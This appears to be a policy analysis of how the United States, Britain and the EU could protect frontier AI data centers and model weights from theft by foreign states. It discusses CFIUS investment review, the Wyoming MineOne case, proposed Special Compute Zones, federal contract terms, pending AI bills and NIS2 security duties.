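A ban on foreign researchers would do serious harm. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at top AI conferences in 2024, 38 percent had done their undergraduate degrees in China. China actively recruits these people, and a researcher who takes a job in Beijing brings much of the knowledge that the ban was supposed to protect.

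In November 2026, Hannas and Chang of CSET discussed allegations that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. China denied the espionage allegations. Hannas and Chang conclude that the public record doesn't establish that any technology changed hands, that Huang did anything improper in a national security sense, or that any particular policy change is justified.

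Hannas and Chang also argue that spying, chip smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct require different evidence and different remedies. For example, if officials tightened chip licensing in response to an unproven attempt to recruit one executive, they would be using a control on shipments to address a recruitment problem. It would be better to warn executives about such attempts and give them someone to call, which NSPM-11 already allows. Hannas and Chang warn that too weak a response can also let sensitive technology leak.

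### Foreign investors and the land next door

A foreign state might also buy a stake in a cluster or the land beside it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, can review foreign takeovers of American businesses and some smaller stakes in sensitive ones. A 2018 law also lets it review certain purchases and leases of land near ports and military sites. It can require safeguards or ask the President to block or undo a deal. The law firm WilmerHale advises data center developers to consider CFIUS when choosing sites and investors. CFIUS can review deals that export licensing does not cover, since a foreign buyer may acquire a business or land without anything being exported.

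The best-known data center case before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) was in Wyoming. In June 2022, MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls nuclear missiles, and installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency. The company didn't notify CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a member of the public. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment and sell the land. Shah and Feldman cite the case as a precedent for concern about who owns and occupies data centers.

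The Wyoming precedent only partly helps AI clusters, because there the government was protecting a missile base from a data center. CFIUS's rules on land list military sites and ports, not private AI clusters. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, happens to be near Dyess Air Force Base, which the Treasury added to the list in 2023, so CFIUS can now review many land purchases within 100 miles of the base. If a cluster is far from any listed site, a Chinese company could buy the warehouse across the road without a federal review, unless some other law prevented it. Congress or the Treasury could add the largest clusters to the list, but the published list would show attackers which clusters to target.

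The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can't review most ordinary customers, such as a Chinese company that rents chips by the hour, because they acquire no stake or land. Shah and Feldman would use CFIUS to block foreign ownership of data centers, and would add baseline standards for access, staff and incoming hardware at any data center that holds sensitive AI projects. CFIUS review is already law, but the baseline standards are only a proposal.

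Export rules help determine when foreign investors must notify CFIUS of a deal in advance. Some investors must do so if the American company has technology that would need an export license to go to the investor's country. When BIS deleted its classification for advanced model weights in November 2026, it also removed one possible trigger for that duty. CFIUS can still open a review on its own initiative, but it first has to find out about the deal, as the Wyoming case showed.

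### Security in exchange for land and contracts

The government can ask for better security when a company wants something from it. In 2025, IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, more than 20 times the computing capacity running at the Abilene site in December 2025. The government would speed up permits, help finance power plants and offer federal land. In return, developers would have to protect the clusters against foreign states. IFP would begin with existing standards for defense contractors and federal cloud services. It says these are incomplete for this purpose, so officials would also help with design, staff screening and test attacks.

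The proposed zones would work much like the security conditions in export licenses, but would apply to data centers in the United States. They also answer the economic argument well, because a company would get its power connection sooner and would no longer lose ground by spending on security. The zones remain a proposal, but the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers in July 2025, and as landlord it can write security terms into the leases.

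The government could also set security requirements through federal contracts. Congress passed the annual defense bill for 2026 with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. One provision requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of digital and physical security standards for the AI it buys. Under NSPM-11, contracts should also prevent any company or adversary from disabling an AI system the military depends on. IAPS proposes using contracts to require incident reports as well.

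These terms protect only what the government uses, so a developer could meet them by building a separate facility for federal customers and leaving its main training cluster unchanged. To protect that cluster, a contract would have to cover the facility where the developer trained the model as well as the one where the government runs it. The Pentagon can insist on that only if the developer wants the contract enough to accept the requirement.

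These measures tie AI companies more closely to the state. *Soft nationalization* predicts that the US government will gain control of AI companies step by step as its security concerns grow, rather than take them over outright. A company that relies on federal land, vetting and contracts would find it hard to refuse further government requests, even those unrelated to security. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

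CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also describes benefits of closer ties, including stronger defense research and intellectual property that is harder to steal. But a cluster that does military work becomes a more attractive target. Separate facilities would help by letting the government isolate its own work without giving it control over everything else the company does.

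### What the President can do and what needs Congress

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) bases its proposals on the principle that protecting the leading AI companies is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions. That goes further than NSPM-11, which lets companies choose whether to take part. The principle follows from the economic argument if the country loses many times more from a theft than the company does.

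A US president can help protect AI computing clusters by sharing intelligence, setting federal contract terms, blocking investments and using the Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) rules to keep out risky foreign equipment. A presidential memorandum probably can't make a company with no federal contract meet a general security standard, and it can't override California's employment law. Both of those steps would require Congress to act.

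Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Like the Remote Access Security Act, any proposal that doesn't pass by January 2027 will have to start again.

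One of these measures, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft included cybersecurity standards for AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for managing their models' risks, ArcaMax reported. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.

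A power to block a model's release wouldn't protect the cluster that holds it. It might make theft more likely, because withholding a model gives others more reason to steal it. A rule that restricts release therefore needs to be paired with security requirements for the cluster.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) comes closer to combining the two. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check compliance, as Pentagon inspectors do in weapons factories. If the safeguards included protection against theft, a model that was very good at hacking would need a well-defended cluster before its developer finished training it. The examiners would need careful vetting,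 since they would be insiders with unusually wide access.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September, which combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care could supply the incentive missing in the economic argument by making developers pay for more of the harm they cause others. But it would improve cluster security only if courts applied it to a company that let someone steal a dangerous model. Overriding state law could also cancel California's requirement that developers publish how they protect unreleased weights.

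RAND studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical factories and health care, to see what AI regulators might learn from them. It warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out of the market. A $200 million program would cost 1 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40 percent for one with revenue of $500 million.

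A revenue threshold spares small firms that expense, but it could entirely exempt a start-up with a dangerous model, and a foreign state doesn't care how much its target earns. Rules based on hazard levels would cover the start-up, but the cost might put it out of business. For the few small firms that need strong protection, the best solution is probably IFP's approach, in which the government provides some of the security itself.

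### British and European duties on data centers

Britain and the European Union have gone further than the United States in regulating data centers themselves. In September 2024, the British government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The change gave operators more support from the security agencies and a dedicated government team to help in an emergency, but it imposed no duties on them. The government proposed duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in Parliament in November 2025.

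The EU sets security duties for data center and cloud providers through NIS2, a 2022 cybersecurity directive. Providers must assess their risks, control access, check their suppliers and staff, and plan how to keep operating after an attack. Managers can be held personally responsible for failures. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law. Many missed the deadline, and in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them.

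The table compares these duties with California's law, one of the closest American equivalents.

| | EU: NIS2 | Britain: the bill as introduced | California: 2025 law on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Data center providers, except most small ones | Data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 if only the owner uses them | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What they must do | Take security measures suited to the risk | Take security measures suited to the risk | For large developers, publish their safety and security practices and follow them |
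| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Highest fine | €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation |

Fines as large as the EU's can give companies a financial reason to invest in security. A developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €400 million under NIS2, so a €200 million security program might seem worthwhile. A $1 million fine would make hardly any difference to that developer.

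NIS2's rules for data center services don't apply to in-house facilities that a company owns and runs for its own purposes, according to the directive's introductory text. A developer that trained only its own models in its own building might therefore be exempt from them, unless it also sold cloud services or came under another part of the directive. The British bill would cover such a building if it met the 10-megawatt threshold, which any cluster comparable to Abilene would exceed many times over.

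Neither the directive nor the bill as introduced sets a standard designed to stop a leading state from stealing a model. Regulators could interpret "suited to the risk" as requiring very strong protection for a cluster with a frontier model, but most of the operators they supervise worry about more ordinary problems, such as ransomware and power cuts. European regulators can at least order the owner of a badly protected data center to improve its security.
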